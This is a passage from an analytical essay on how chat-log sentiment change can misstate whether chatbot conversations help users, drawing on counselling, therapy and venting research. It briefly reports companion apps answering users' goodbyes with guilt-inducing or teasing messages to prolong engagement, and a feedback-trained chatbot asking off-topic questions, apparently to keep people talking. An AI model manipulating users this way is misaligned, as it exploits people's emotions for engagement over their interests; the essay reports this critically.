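A company may accept all this and reply that it mainly wants to compare one model with another. If thanks, topic order and low starting points inflate every score by the same amount, the inflation disappears when one average is subtracted from the other. In symbols, for versions A and B of a chatbot:

measured difference = (effect of B - effect of A) + (distortion in B - distortion in A)

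Here "effect" means the change in feeling that a version causes, as far as it shows in the user's words. The comparison is sound if the second bracketed term is zero.

Comparing two versions of a chatbot can cancel out some of these distortions if the company assigns users to them at random in the same week, with the same interface and the same classifier. Both versions then get people who are, on average, at equally low points and have equally painful things to describe. Natural recovery, regression to the mean, and errors the classifier would make with either version add about the same amount to both averages. Comparing this year's logs with last year's is much less reliable, because different people may be using the product for different reasons.

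Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but their conversations can still end differently because the ending depends partly on what the chatbot writes. Suppose version A finishes with a plain answer, and users' thanks raise 10% of closing blocks by one label. Version B finishes with "I'm so glad you told me about this", and 30% of its users reply with similar warmth, raising their closing blocks by the same amount. These replies inflate average measured sentiment by 0.05 for A and 0.15 for B, so B scores 0.10 higher even if it helped nobody more than A did.

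De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user in chats with popular companion apps and end each chat with a goodbye. The apps answered 37% of the goodbyes with an emotionally manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted that there was more to tell. In controlled experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The researchers attributed this increase to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

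These tactics can change the score by changing which messages fall in the last block. If a user says a friendly goodbye and then sends three irritated replies, the goodbye drops out of the last block, where it would have stayed if the app had let her go. The less manipulative app would therefore score better, which is the right result, but part of its lead would come from a conventional polite phrase.

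The design of the chat interface can also raise expressed sentiment. *Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?* describes an experimental interface that suggests a ready-made message of thanks for the user to send. If a company added this feature to only one version of its chatbot, users of that version would probably sound more grateful from the first day, even if both versions used the same model.

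The chatbot's tone may have a similar influence. Schneider and colleagues found that users became more polite after their first message, and one explanation they offer is that people start to imitate the style of the replies. The Oxford group's early finding that users tend to be more positive when Claude is warm fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If people do imitate the chatbot, users will say warmer goodbyes to a warmer model, and it will get a better sentiment score even if its advice is identical.

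The problem becomes more serious if developers use the score to train a model. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), researchers improved a chatbot by favouring replies that had drawn certain reactions from users. Rewarding positive sentiment together with longer conversations made unfriendly and controversial messages less common. But the chatbot also asked many more off-topic questions, possibly because they kept people talking. A developer who then compared the old and new versions by sentiment would be judging the new one by much the same signal used to train it.

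Early departures can even make the worse version look better. In the example of 100 people, 15 of the 30 who were getting more upset left early, and the average rose to +0.09. Suppose another version annoys such people so much that 25 of the 30 leave:

average change = (30 × 0.5 - 5 × 0.5) / 75 = +0.17

The version that fewer people were willing to keep using now scores nearly twice as high as the other. Assigning users at random doesn't prevent this, because they leave after they are assigned. The company can guard against it by reporting how many of the people who started a conversation with each version reached the threshold.

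Comparisons between different kinds of conversation are weaker still, because users choose whether to seek counselling or coaching. Suppose people who want counselling open at -0.5 on average and people who want coaching open at -0.1, and that both groups usually sound neutral. With a correlation of 0.4, regression to the mean alone would produce a rise of 0.3 for counselling and 0.06 for coaching. Counselling would seem to do five times as much good even if the chatbot had no effect. Matching conversations by their opening score, as the Alibaba researchers did for customer service, removes some of the difference. But users with the same opening score may still differ in how they usually sound, how fast they recover and how readily they say thank you.

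An easy check is to score every conversation with and without the closing remarks. If version B leads by 0.10 with the goodbyes and by 0.01 without them, most of its advantage was in the goodbyes. Schegloff and Sacks point out that "OK" and "thank you" have other uses besides ending a conversation, so a program that removes closing remarks should take into account where these words appear. For example, it should keep "Thank you, I've never told anyone that before" in the middle of a chat.

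All of these comparisons are between chatbot users. A randomly assigned comparison group could instead write in a diary, call a friend or just wait, and any natural recovery would show up in both groups. But people who just wait write no messages to score for sentiment, so the researcher has to ask everyone how they feel.

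## Written sentiment compared with self-reported feeling

Chat logs cannot show whether users' mood improves as their messages become more positive. In the trial reported in *GenAI-DBT*, researchers measured both. Students' messages became much more positive during a session, but their self-reported mood barely changed.

### Messages and moods from the same sessions

The researchers randomly assigned 45 university students to three ways of learning mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who struggle to manage their emotions. One group had web pages and videos, another had the same material plus a general-purpose chatbot, and the third had a coaching chatbot that took students through exercises based on situations in their own lives. After 30 days, 42 students had finished.

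Before and after practising, students chose one of five emojis, from crying to very happy, which the researchers converted to 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 or 10. For the text, a language model estimated how likely it was that a message was negative, neutral or positive. The researchers turned these probabilities (P) into a score, also from 0 to 10:

score = 0 × P(negative) + 5 × P(neutral) + 10 × P(positive)

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister sends a first message that the model rates as 80% likely to be negative, 15% neutral and 5% positive. The message scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. If her grateful goodbye gets the same percentages in reverse, it scores 8.75, so her sentiment change is +7.5. Her mood change would be only +2.5 if she moved up one emoji, from slightly sad to neutral.

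These are the average changes in the trial:

| | Coaching chatbot | General chatbot | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, first to last message (0 to 10) | +4.28 | +1.59 | no chat |
| Reported mood, before to after (0 to 10) | +0.61 | +0.14 | +0.31 |
| Mindful attention over 30 days (higher is better) | +3.36 | +5.54 | -0.33 |
| Difficulty managing emotions over 30 days (lower is better) | -7.14 | -8.46 | -6.27 |

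In the coaching group, written sentiment rose by more than 40% of its scale, while self-reported mood rose by about a quarter of one step on the emoji scale. The median mood change was zero in all three groups.

Sentiment rose more with the coaching chatbot than with the general one (p = .02, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about twice in a hundred trials). Chance could easily explain the difference in mood (p = .23), and the questionnaires at the end of the 30 days showed no clear difference between the groups either. The general chatbot's users improved slightly more on both questionnaires, although the sentiment of their messages had risen far less, but such differences mean little in groups this small.

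To check whether misread messages could explain the gap between sentiment and mood, two people rated the first and last messages from 34 sessions without knowing which came first. Their ratings of the change agreed well with the program's, with an intraclass correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed on the direction of the change in 28 of the 34 sessions. This test is more relevant than Anthropic's checks of its classifier on film reviews and tweets, because it covers changes within real chats. The students' messages did sound more positive, so the program's mistakes cannot be the main reason sentiment rose so much more than mood.

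### What so small a trial can show

The trial was too small to show whether the coaching chatbot improved mood. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread within them so that effects on different scales can be compared, was 0.99 for sentiment and 0.49 for mood. The two chatbot groups had only 14 and 13 students, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the mood effect is -0.3 to 1.3, which includes both no effect and an effect larger than the one on sentiment. If the true effect were 0.5, a trial of this size would detect it only about one time in four. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 63 students in each group.

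The two effects don't necessarily differ just because one is statistically significant and the other is not. The interval for sentiment, roughly 0.2 to 1.8, overlaps most of the interval for mood.

Many mood ratings are missing. The coaching group has valid ratings for 178 of 206 practice sessions, but the general chatbot group has them for only 87 of 152. At least 57 sessions with the general chatbot have a sentiment score but no mood change to compare it with. If students tended to skip the second emoji when they felt no better, the general chatbot's mood figure is too high and the coaching chatbot's real advantage was larger. If they skipped it because they were relieved and had moved on, that figure is too low and the advantage was smaller.

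The mood result also depends on how the researchers average it. For the figures in the table, they first averaged each student's sessions, so every student counts equally. When they average by day instead, the coaching chatbot's lead in mood shrinks from 0.47 to 0.18, while its lead in sentiment stays at about 2.7 or 2.8 points.

Five emojis make a coarse scale. A student who feels a little calmer may well pick the same face again, and one who starts at "very happy" has no happier face to choose. The scale therefore probably misses some small improvements that a 100-point scale would detect. It can still show improvement across sessions, since a student who moves up one face in every fourth session will average about +0.6.

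The coaching may also have produced upbeat endings. The chatbot is instructed to acknowledge distress and offer something to practise. A student who began with "I'm panicking about my exam" might finish by answering an exercise with "I'd notice the thought and let it pass". The second message sounds much better, but the student may only be giving the expected answer. One participant told an interviewer that the chatbot was "always pushing the steps forward". Students also typically wrote seven messages per conversation with the coaching chatbot and three with the general one, so their wording had more time to change. The gap between words and mood may be smaller in ordinary chats, which contain fewer exercises.

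The researchers also excluded students with more severe depression or any suicidal thoughts. It remains unclear how well wording tracks mood in very distressed people.

The trial's records could answer the question more directly. Sessions with both measurements could be used to check whether the students whose written sentiment rose most also tended to pick a happier emoji. The paper analyses sentiment and mood separately and does not report whether they are correlated. A strong correlation would mean that sentiment exaggerates changes in mood but is still informative about them. Without one, a rise in a student's sentiment would be almost no evidence of whether that student felt better.

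### Conversations in which wording predicted happiness

A larger study by Heffner and colleagues, *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, did find a link between wording and self-reported happiness. In it, 334 American adults each had three conversations of about five minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot, on randomly assigned topics ranging from gratitude to guilt. After each conversation, they rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Another 193 people wrote short journal entries on the same topics instead. Separate copies of GPT-4 scored the sentiment of all the text from 0 to 10.

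People whose messages sounded more positive said they were happier afterwards. Each extra point of sentiment in the user's messages went with 1.19 extra points of happiness on a 100-point scale, and each extra point in the chatbot's messages went with 0.94. Each link held when the researchers accounted for the other. Both links are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. With the chatbot's tone held constant, a user whose messages scored 7 for sentiment would be expected to feel about 5 points happier than one whose messages scored 3.

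Part of the link between written sentiment and self-reported feeling comes from the topics people write about. Someone who has to write about a time when their feelings were hurt will use unhappy words, and may also feel less happy for a while.

The researchers also fitted a model that includes sentiment change. It predicts happiness from the tone of the first message compared with neutral, which is 5, and from how far later messages depart from the first:

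happiness = constant + 2.20 × (first - 5) + 0.55 × (middle - first) + 0.97 × (last - first)

The last term is the sentiment change, calculated from single messages. Its weight is positive and statistically significant, so of two people who opened in the same tone, the one who ended more positively tended to be happier. This is good evidence that sentiment change carries some information about mood.

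The same equation shows why a rise on its own is a poor guide. Consider two people who each write only two messages, so that the middle term drops out. One goes from 3 to 6, and the other stays at 6:

- rising from 3 to 6: 2.20 × (-2) + 0.97 × 3 = -1.5
- staying at 6: 2.20 × 1 + 0.97 × 0 = +2.2

The model predicts that the person whose sentiment never changed will be almost 4 points happier than the one whose sentiment rose by 3. The person whose sentiment rose may still have gained more from the conversation, but participants rated their happiness only after each conversation, so the study cannot show who gained. The predictions are also imprecise, with a typical error of 23 points out of 100 on conversations the researchers had set aside for testing.

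For some topics, sentiment and mood seem to have gone in opposite directions. When people talked about positive topics, such as gratitude or their perfect day, their messages became slightly less positive as the conversation went on. Yet they finished happier than people who had written journal entries on positive topics. An analyst with only the logs would have concluded that these conversations left people slightly worse off. The comparison is weakened by the paper's description of two separate samples, with the chatbot users almost eight years older on average. But their first messages were no more positive than the journal entries, which suggests that the two groups started out in a similar mood.

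Some of the rise in sentiment may also come from users copying the chatbot's tone. On negative topics, the tone of a user's next message depended more on the chatbot's previous message than on the user's own previous message. The chatbot's tone accounted for 68.6% of the variation that the two together explained. Users may have been imitating its style, as Schneider and colleagues suggested, or the chatbot may have cheered them up.

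### Cheerful people and cheerful moments

Written sentiment can correlate with happiness for two reasons. Cheerful people may write more cheerfully than gloomy people, or the same person may write more cheerfully when her mood improves. A change in sentiment compares a user with herself, so it is a good measure of mood only if the second is true.

Suppose Ann's messages always sound like an 8 out of 10 for happiness, and she usually feels that happy, while Ben's always sound like a 3, and he usually feels that way. Their messages are a good guide to which of them is generally happier. But on the day Ann's father dies, she feels much worse and her messages still sound like an 8.

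Studies that measure each person once can show only differences between people, not whether someone's words change when their wellbeing does. For instance, *When I am sixty-four… evaluating language markers of well-being* analysed what 701 people wrote about healthy ageing and found that word choice predicted their scores on wellbeing scales. Even between people, the link can be weak. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) compared the emotion words of 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users with measures of their emotions and found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2.

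*The Language of Well-Being* compared the emotion words that 185 students used with the emotions they reported four times a day. The students wore a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes. The study subtracted each student's own average from each of their scores to measure how far the student was above or below their usual level. Across 1,579 matched observations, the students' use of emotion words had no significant link with the emotions they reported. A program counted the emotion words from a list, a crude method that would count "great" as positive even in "a great amount".

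When written sentiment fails to match how people feel, the method of counting emotion words may be more at fault than the writing itself. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, reported four studies in which young adults recorded how they felt throughout the day. The number of emotion words in their Facebook posts neither predicted their feelings nor was predicted by them. But human judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were consistently predicted how the writers felt. This is encouraging for analyses of chatbot logs, because a language model can take context into account, as a human judge does.

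How closely people's words match their mood also depends on what they are talking about. *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues, 2022) followed 60 people for two weeks and asked about their emotions ten times a day. After each survey, participants could record a message about what they had been doing and how it made them feel. The significant correlations between the words in these recordings and participants' momentary emotions ranged from 0.11 to 0.25. For the ordinary text that people typed on their phones, the significant correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.10, explaining at most 1% of the variation in how people felt, and none involved emotion words.

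People's words seem to match their feelings best when the feelings are the subject. In *The words of our inner worlds*, participants described their dreams and moments of mind-wandering, and rated how positive and negative each episode was. Their emotion words correlated with these ratings both between people and within the same person. But this is an easier test than inferring someone's mood from a chat about a letter, because the participants described and rated the same episode.

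If so, sentiment is probably a better guide to mood at the start of an affective conversation than at the end. The woman's first messages are about how she feels, while most of her later ones are about the letter. Subtracting one score from the other therefore compares a fairly informative measure of mood with a much less informative one.

More advanced language models improve the results only slightly. In *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026) collected 12,285 short phone recordings in which 934 young adults in the United States described their situation, thoughts and feelings. The participants also rated their emotions. A language model turned each transcript into a list of numbers, and a second model learned to predict the ratings from those numbers. For people it had not been trained on, its predictions had a correlation of 0.36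 with self-rated contentment and 0.23 with self-rated sadness. Models that used word counts did almost as well, at 0.33 and 0.22.

Even these modest figures may overstate how well a chatbot company's sentiment score reflects users' feelings. Koch and colleagues trained their models on people's own reports of how they felt, whereas a sentiment classifier only rates the tone of the text. Their correlations also combine differences between people with changes within a person. The weaker result for sadness matters especially to anyone searching logs for distressed users.

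To see what such correlations mean for one user, suppose that her tone and her mood both vary around their usual levels in a bell-shaped curve, with a correlation of r. When she sounds more positive than usual, the probability that she also feels better than usual is:

probability = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The probability is 53% if r is 0.10, 58% if r is 0.25, and 62% if r is 0.36. Chance alone would give 50%, so a rise in one person's sentiment is weak evidence that she feels better.

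As with classifier errors, random mismatches between tone and mood largely cancel out in an average over many conversations, but mismatches in one direction, such as those caused by polite thanks, do not. A company could check for these by asking a random sample of users to rate their mood before and after a conversation. With 2,500 pairs of ratings, it could estimate the correlation between changes in sentiment and changes in mood to within about 0.04, and measure how much the average rise in sentiment exceeded any rise in mood.

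## Counselling and crisis-line transcripts

Some text counselling services ask people how they feel after a conversation, and their transcripts are the closest human comparison to emotional conversations with a chatbot. People write in about similar problems, such as family quarrels, break-ups and exams, and the counsellor sees only what they write. On Crisis Text Line, a free crisis service, conversations average 25 messages, according to *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (2020). Its counsellors get 30 hours of training and try to guide people towards a calmer state of mind, so if a change in sentiment is a good sign of benefit anywhere, it should be here.

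### A dip before the rise

Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling*, tracked sentiment through 6,207 sessions at Open Up, a free service for young people in Hong Kong. All were first visits, averaging about an hour. In a survey beforehand, 34.2% of users said they had thought about hurting or killing themselves in the previous two weeks.

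GPT-4 labelled each of the users' 151,668 messages as negative (-1), neutral (0) or positive (+1). The researchers report that it labels Cantonese counselling messages with 95.3% accuracy. They then split each session into five segments with equal numbers of messages and averaged the user's scores in each segment. Finally, a statistical model sorted the sessions into groups with similar curves. The researchers tried between one and six groups, and three fitted best:

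- Dip then rebound (63.1% of sessions): users sounded more negative in the second segment, stayed low in the third, and then recovered, most of all in the fifth.
- Steady improvement (18.9%): sentiment stayed level at first and then rose gradually.
- Deterioration (18.0%): sentiment fell until the third segment and stayed low.

The model assigns each session to the group it most probably belongs to, so some sessions in the first group may not show a clear dip. Its curves can also bend only once, so a session in which the user recovered and then sank again would still be assigned to one of these groups.

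Fu and colleagues think the dip comes from users exploring their problem before the counsellor starts to help with it. That is plausible, since talking about something painful can hurt at first. The paper gives scores for one sample session from each group:

| Segment | Dip then rebound | Steady improvement | Deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.75 | -0.78 | -0.67 |
| 2 | -1.00 | -0.56 | -0.71 |
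| 3 | -1.00 | -0.56 | -0.83 |
| 4 | -0.40 | -0.11 | -0.86 |
| 5 | +0.60 | -0.11 | -0.86 |

The user in the first of these sessions arrived sad, sank into hopelessness and self-doubt, then agreed with the counsellor's suggestions and ended up optimistic. The sentiment change depends on where the log stops:

- after the fifth segment: 0.60 - (-0.75) = +1.35
- after the third segment: -1.00 - (-0.75) = -0.25

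Halfway through, this user sounded worse than the user whose session ended badly, and their sentiment had also fallen further. An analyst asked to identify the failing session at that point would have chosen the one that ended best.

Some of the rebound may be politeness, because the codebook counts gratitude as positive, along with hope and encouragement. This user thanked the counsellors in the fourth segment. Users wrote about 24 messages per session, or roughly five per segment. Suppose the last segment had three positive messages and two neutral ones, which gives the +0.60. If one of the positive messages was only a thank-you and the scorer counted it as neutral, the segment would fall to +0.40 and the change to +1.15, which is still most of the rise. Across the whole sample, though, users sent only about two positive messages per session, so a single thank-you could easily be half of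 a user's positive messages.

### Leaving before the rebound

Users in the deterioration group were far more likely to leave early than those in the dip-then-rebound group. Leaving early meant stopping abruptly, without agreeing with the counsellor to finish or giving any sign that they were about to go. The odds of leaving early, which are the number who left early divided by the number who didn't, were 9.76 times as high in the deterioration group. If 20 in 100 users in the dip-then-rebound group left early (odds of 0.25), then about 71 in 100 in the deterioration group did (odds of 2.44). The 20 is a guess, but it would fit the overall rate of 28.6%.

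People who felt worse may have given up, and Fu and colleagues suggest that leaving early may be a sign of dissatisfaction. But early leavers would sound somewhat worse even if the counselling had worked equally well for everyone. Users who leave without saying goodbye don't send the closing thanks that would raise the sentiment of the last segment. Users who leave during the dip miss the rebound, and the method doesn't account for this because it divides every session into five equal parts, however short the session was. As a result, the first half of a session that was going well can look like a complete session that went badly. The researchers could test this by cutting the completed sessions off at the point where early leavers usually stop, then checking whether the early leavers still sounded worse.

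They also did not check the trajectories against any later outcome. Open Up surveys users after the session, and 83.0% of respondents called it helpful, but only 20.7% of users responded, and the authors don't report whether the answers differed between the three groups. They did record who used the service again, and users in the steady-improvement group were slightly more likely to return than those in the dip-then-rebound group (odds ratio 1.20). That could mean these users liked the service or still needed it. The authors conclude that text counselling can improve how most users feel within a session, but their evidence for this is the wording of the messages.

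### A rise whether or not people felt better

An older study did have people's own ratings to compare with the wording. Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, analysed 80,885 text-message conversations between people in distress and counsellors at a non-profit crisis service. Afterwards the service asked, "How are you feeling now? Better, same, or worse?" and got an answer in 15,555 cases (19.2%). The authors compared the people who said "better" with those who said "same" or "worse".

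Althoff and colleagues measured sentiment as the share of positive words among all the emotion words a person used, so a score below 0.5 means that most were negative. People always started below 0.5 and became more positive as the conversation went on, whether or not they later said they felt better. An analyst who took any rise as a sign of benefit would therefore have counted many conversations as successes even though the person told the service they didn't feel better. Sentiment jumped at the very end in both groups, which the researchers attributed to people customarily thanking the counsellor even when they don't feel better.

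The size of the rise was still informative. The gap between the two groups widened over the conversation, so sentiment rose more, on average, among people who ended up feeling better. The paper shows this difference in a chart but does not quantify it. Even if it did, a difference between averages would not show how well the size of the rise distinguishes individual good conversations from bad ones.

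In the same paper, the authors trained a model to tell the two kinds of conversation apart from the first 80% of the messages. Using all the words from both sides, it scored 0.708. This means that, given one conversation of each kind, it would rank them correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sentiment change reduces the user's messages to a single number, so it would probably do worse.

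Seeing how the conversations ended improved the model's score considerably. A version that saw only the counsellor's messages scored 0.652 after 80% of the conversation and 0.716 after all of it, which the authors attribute to lines such as "I'm glad you feel better". The counsellor had presumably noticed some sign of improvement by then, so these closings are not just politeness.

Some invented figures show what happens when a rise is common in both groups. Out of 100 people, suppose that 60 feel better and 40 do not. Sentiment rises for 85% of the first group (51 people) and 70% of the second (28 people):

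- felt better, among the 79 whose sentiment rose: 51/79 = 65%
- felt better, among the 21 whose sentiment did not rise: 9/21 = 43%

Without the text, the estimated chance that a person felt better is 60%. A rise in expressed sentiment increases that estimate to only 65%, while the lack of a rise lowers it to 43%. If rises are as common in chatbot logs as in these transcripts, a company would learn more from the conversations in which sentiment did not rise.

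The ratings have weaknesses too. Four out of five people did not answer the rating question, and those who left angry may have been the least willing to. The question also covers only mood straight after the conversation, not wellbeing.

The transcripts also support two of the explanations for how sentiment could rise without the conversation helping. Althoff and colleagues had a program divide the conversations into five stages without telling it what the stages should be. People brought up their problem before the fourth stage. The most typical words in their messages were about pastimes in the fourth stage, such as "writing", "music" and "reading", and in the fifth they were "goodnight", "bye", "thank", "thanks" and "appreciate". So human counselling also moves from trouble to plans to thanks. People were also more likely to use positive emotion words if the counsellor had just used some,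 which fits the idea that users copy the tone of the replies they get.

### Within one session and over months of therapy

Syzdek analysed 20 psychotherapy sessions with a word-counting program. According to Fu and colleagues' summary of the results, clients' sentiment tended to fall during a session but rise from one session to the next.

Sentiment can fall within each session and still rise from one session to the next. Suppose a client's sentiment goes from -0.2 to -0.4 in the first session, and from +0.1 to -0.1 in the tenth. It falls by 0.2 both times, but it is 0.3 higher throughout the tenth session than at the same points in the first. An analyst with one session per client, like the one conversation per user in Anthropic's sample, would see only the falls. Syzdek had no formal measure of outcome, so the study cannot show that these clients got better, and 20 sessions is a very small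 sample.

Eberhardt, Schaffrath and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding emotions*, compared sentiment with patients' own reports. They used transcripts of 85 sessions with 35 patients at a clinic in Germany, who rated their emotions at the end of each session. In sessions where patients' language was more positive than usual for them, they also tended to report more positive emotions (r = 0.35). This correlation is stronger than the within-person correlations in the phone studies, perhaps because therapy is mostly about feelings.

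The same patients also rated whether they had engaged emotionally with their problems, which therapists generally want them to do. Their language was less positive in the sessions where they said they had (r = -0.41), and somewhat more positive in sessions where they felt they had learned to cope better. So a session can sound gloomy because the patient is doing difficult and useful work, and a therapist trying to maximise sentiment would have a reason to steer the patient away from that work.

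Patients who used more negative language than other patients reported more severe symptoms over the past week (r = 0.66). But when a patient's language was more negative than usual for them, their symptoms were not reliably worse (r = 0.18). *The association of transformer-based sentiment analysis with symptom distress and deterioration* reports a correlation of -0.34 between the sentiment of a client's session and symptom distress.

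Eberhardt and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for starting levels, patients whose language became more positive from session to session had less anxiety and less overall distress once treatment ended. This is encouraging, but the study had only 29 patients, with two to four transcripts each. It also ran 44 hypothesis tests without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual threshold about two would be significant by chance alone.

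A much larger study had similar results. Vartiainen, Hull and Nook (2026), in *The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes*, examined messages from 6,229 clients of Talkspace, a company that offers therapy by text message and employs one of the authors. Clients filled in questionnaires on depression and anxiety about every three weeks. Their language became more positive during therapy, and more positive language came before improvements in symptoms. The study included only clients who completed at least three questionnaires over six weeks or more, so it leaves out those who quit sooner.

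This is good evidence that expressed sentiment can track wellbeing, but it concerns a different measure from the one in Anthropic's analysis. Vartiainen and colleagues averaged the sentiment of all the messages a client sent over three weeks and compared that average with the client's symptoms. They did not test whether clients whose expressed sentiment rose during a single exchange did better afterwards. Malgaroli (2026) criticises earlier work for averaging over sessions or weeks, because this hides swings within a session that may matter clinically. For a chatbot company, a user's average sentiment over a month, compared with the same user's average the month before, is probably a better guide than the rise in any one conversation. To calculate it, the company would have to link a user's conversations over time, which its privacy rules may forbid.

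### Similar endings, different paths

In some counselling transcripts nobody has any feelings at all, because a language model wrote both sides. Researchers use these synthetic dialogues to train and test counselling chatbots. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, compared eight synthetic collections with 1,300 real chats between people seeking support and trained peer supporters. (They also examined two partly real collections.)

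Of the real chats, 95.2% began with a negative message from the person seeking help and 67.3% ended with a positive one. In CACTUS, a synthetic collection, the figures were 95.3% and 78.2%. Judged by sentiment change, the synthetic chats did at least as well as the real ones, even though they involved no real patient who could benefit. Their endings also depended heavily on how the researchers had set up the models. In PsyChain, another synthetic collection, 88.2% of dialogues ended positively, but when two models took turns as patient and counsellor without further constraints, only 7.2% did.

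The real and synthetic conversations were less alike between the beginning and the end. Real people's sentiment changed from one of their messages to the next about 39% of the time. The supporter's latest message also helped predict the sentiment of the person's next one, even after Gong and colleagues controlled for how far the conversation had progressed. In all eight synthetic collections, the emotion in the counsellor's message was a weaker predictor, and the models seemed to follow a schedule for recovery. Comparing only the sentiment at the beginning and end therefore cannot distinguish a person who responds to good support from a script that ends happily.

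In the real chats, about half of the fall in distress came in the final fifth of the conversation. Gratitude was the most common emotion label after "neutral", at 9.6% of the help-seekers' messages, and it is scored as low distress, so part of the late fall is probably help-seekers saying thank you. The relief also didn't always last. After the first message that counted as recovered, only about half of the later messages did.

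A language model assigned the emotion labels, and two other models that the authors tried agreed with it fairly well.

### From counsellors to chatbots

The dip probably carries over to chatbots, at least for users who come to talk through something painful, because it seems to arise from describing the problem. But more chatbot conversations may end during the dip. A counsellor works towards an ending and usually agrees with the user when to stop, whereas a chatbot user can stop at any time. Anthropic's analysis includes conversations with as few as six user messages, a quarter of the average at Open Up. Many of these chats would end during the dip if it comes after a certain number of messages, but not if it comes at a certain fraction of the conversation. Fu and colleagues rescaled every session to the same length, so their results don't show which is true.

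Saying thank you can raise a person's sentiment score at the end of a conversation with either a volunteer or a chatbot. The effect is perhaps smaller with a chatbot, since people may thank a volunteer who has spent an hour with them more warmly than they thank a program.

The size of the sentiment rises on crisis lines is not a benchmark for chatbots, because people who contact a crisis service start out very low. At Open Up, two-thirds of users' messages were negative. A chatbot with a smaller average rise than a crisis line may have less distressed users.

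A company also can't assume that sentiment rises for the same reasons in chatbot conversations as in crisis counselling. Crisis counsellors follow a protocol that sometimes makes a conversation sound worse. Althoff and colleagues found that more successful counsellors asked about suicidal thoughts in their first substantial reply more often than less successful ones (13.5% against 10.3%). A truthful "yes" to that question would score as negative. A chatbot that never asked might show a larger rise than a counsellor who did, but it would leave the user's most serious problem unmentioned.

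## Experiments on venting and emotional disclosure

Transcripts rarely show how a person fared after a counselling session. Psychologists have used experiments to study how people fare after one everyday remedy, telling somebody about a painful event. They randomly assign people to talk about the event or do something else, then ask them about it again days or weeks later.

These experiments distinguish relief from recovery. Relief is feeling better, or feeling that the conversation helped. Recovery means that the event itself has become less upsetting to think about. Venting is expressing negative feelings to a listener in order to feel relief, and most people expect it to bring both relief and recovery. *Social Sharing of Emotion, Emotional Recovery, and Interpersonal Aspects* (Zech, Rimé and Nils, 2004) cites a survey of 1,024 laypeople in which 89% agreed that talking about an emotional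 experience brings relief.

### Feeling helped without recovering

*Is talking about an emotional experience helpful?* (Zech and Rimé, 2005) reports two experiments that tested this belief. The earlier chapter by Zech and colleagues appears to describe the same experiments in more detail. In one experiment, people talked to an interviewer for 20 minutes. Some talked about their feelings about the most upsetting event of their lives, some about the facts of such an event, and the rest about something trivial. They rated the event's emotional impact beforehand, straight afterwards, a week later and two months later.

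In the other experiment, 278 psychology students each interviewed two volunteers who had not got over a recent bad event. One talked about that event for half an hour, while the other talked about a different emotional event or a trivial topic, or did not talk at all. All the volunteers rated their bad event again three days later.

The emotional impact fell over time in every group, and no further among people who had talked about their feelings. Yet these people were more likely to say the session had done them good. In the second experiment, they called it more useful and more relieving than the control groups did, and said it had helped them put their thoughts in order. Without the control groups, the researchers might have credited the session with the fall in emotional impact.

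Other studies by the same group had similar results. People who had talked more about an event had recovered from it no more than people who had talked less, and events people had kept secret upset them no more than events they had shared. But Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, cite two earlier experiments in which people watched a distressing film and then talked about it. When they saw it again 48 hours later, they felt less stressed or more positive than people who had only watched it.

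Talking about a distressing event can bring relief without aiding recovery, and may even do harm. In psychological debriefing, people who have just been through a potentially traumatic event meet as a group to describe what happened and what the worst part was. According to Zech and colleagues, a large majority of participants found these sessions useful. A review of six randomised trials found less psychological illness in two, no difference in two and some worse outcomes in the other two. A later meta-analysis concluded that debriefing did not reduce trauma symptoms and might make them worse.

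### Comfort and rethinking

Whether talking helps people recover seems to depend on how the listener responds. Nils and Rimé showed 89 people a nine-and-a-half-minute film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. Each person then discussed it for five to ten minutes with a friend, partner or sibling. The researchers had told these listeners how to respond.

The researchers had half of the listeners be warm and sympathetic and the rest stay emotionally neutral. Half of each group also encouraged the viewer to see the film differently, for example by pointing out that such footage had led to tougher laws and closed the livestock markets it showed. Two days later, the viewers watched the film again.

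| Listener | Upset right after talking (1 to 10) | Upset after second viewing (1 to 10) | Felt benefit (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 4.47 |
| Comforting and prompting rethinking | 6.50 | 6.09 | 4.62 |
| Neutral and prompting rethinking | 5.82 | 5.30 | 4.23 |
| Neutral only | 6.65 | 7.02 | 3.70 |

People whose listener prompted them to rethink the film were less upset, both straight after talking and two days later, when the difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Comfort made people more upset straight after talking and made no significant difference two days later. Comforted people still tended to say that the conversation had made them feel better and reduced their negative feelings, although chance could plausibly explain this last difference (p < .10).

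Comfort did have other benefits. Right after the conversation, comforted people felt closer to their listener and less lonely, but both effects had disappeared two days later.

Nils and Rimé explain the results by arguing that retelling a bad experience brings it back to mind with the same interpretation, which produces the same emotion. The emotion weakens only if the interpretation changes. They cite a 2004 experiment in which people talked about a distressing film to a supportive listener, to a listener who challenged their view of it, or alone. Only those with the challenging listener recovered better than people who did not talk at all.

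A film about strangers is a poor model of a family quarrel, and the listeners had unusually good material because the laws had actually changed. But the result suggests that the woman who quarrelled with her sister might get over the birthday quarrel sooner with a chatbot that helped her understand her sister's reaction than with one that only expressed sympathy.

### Anger and going over it again

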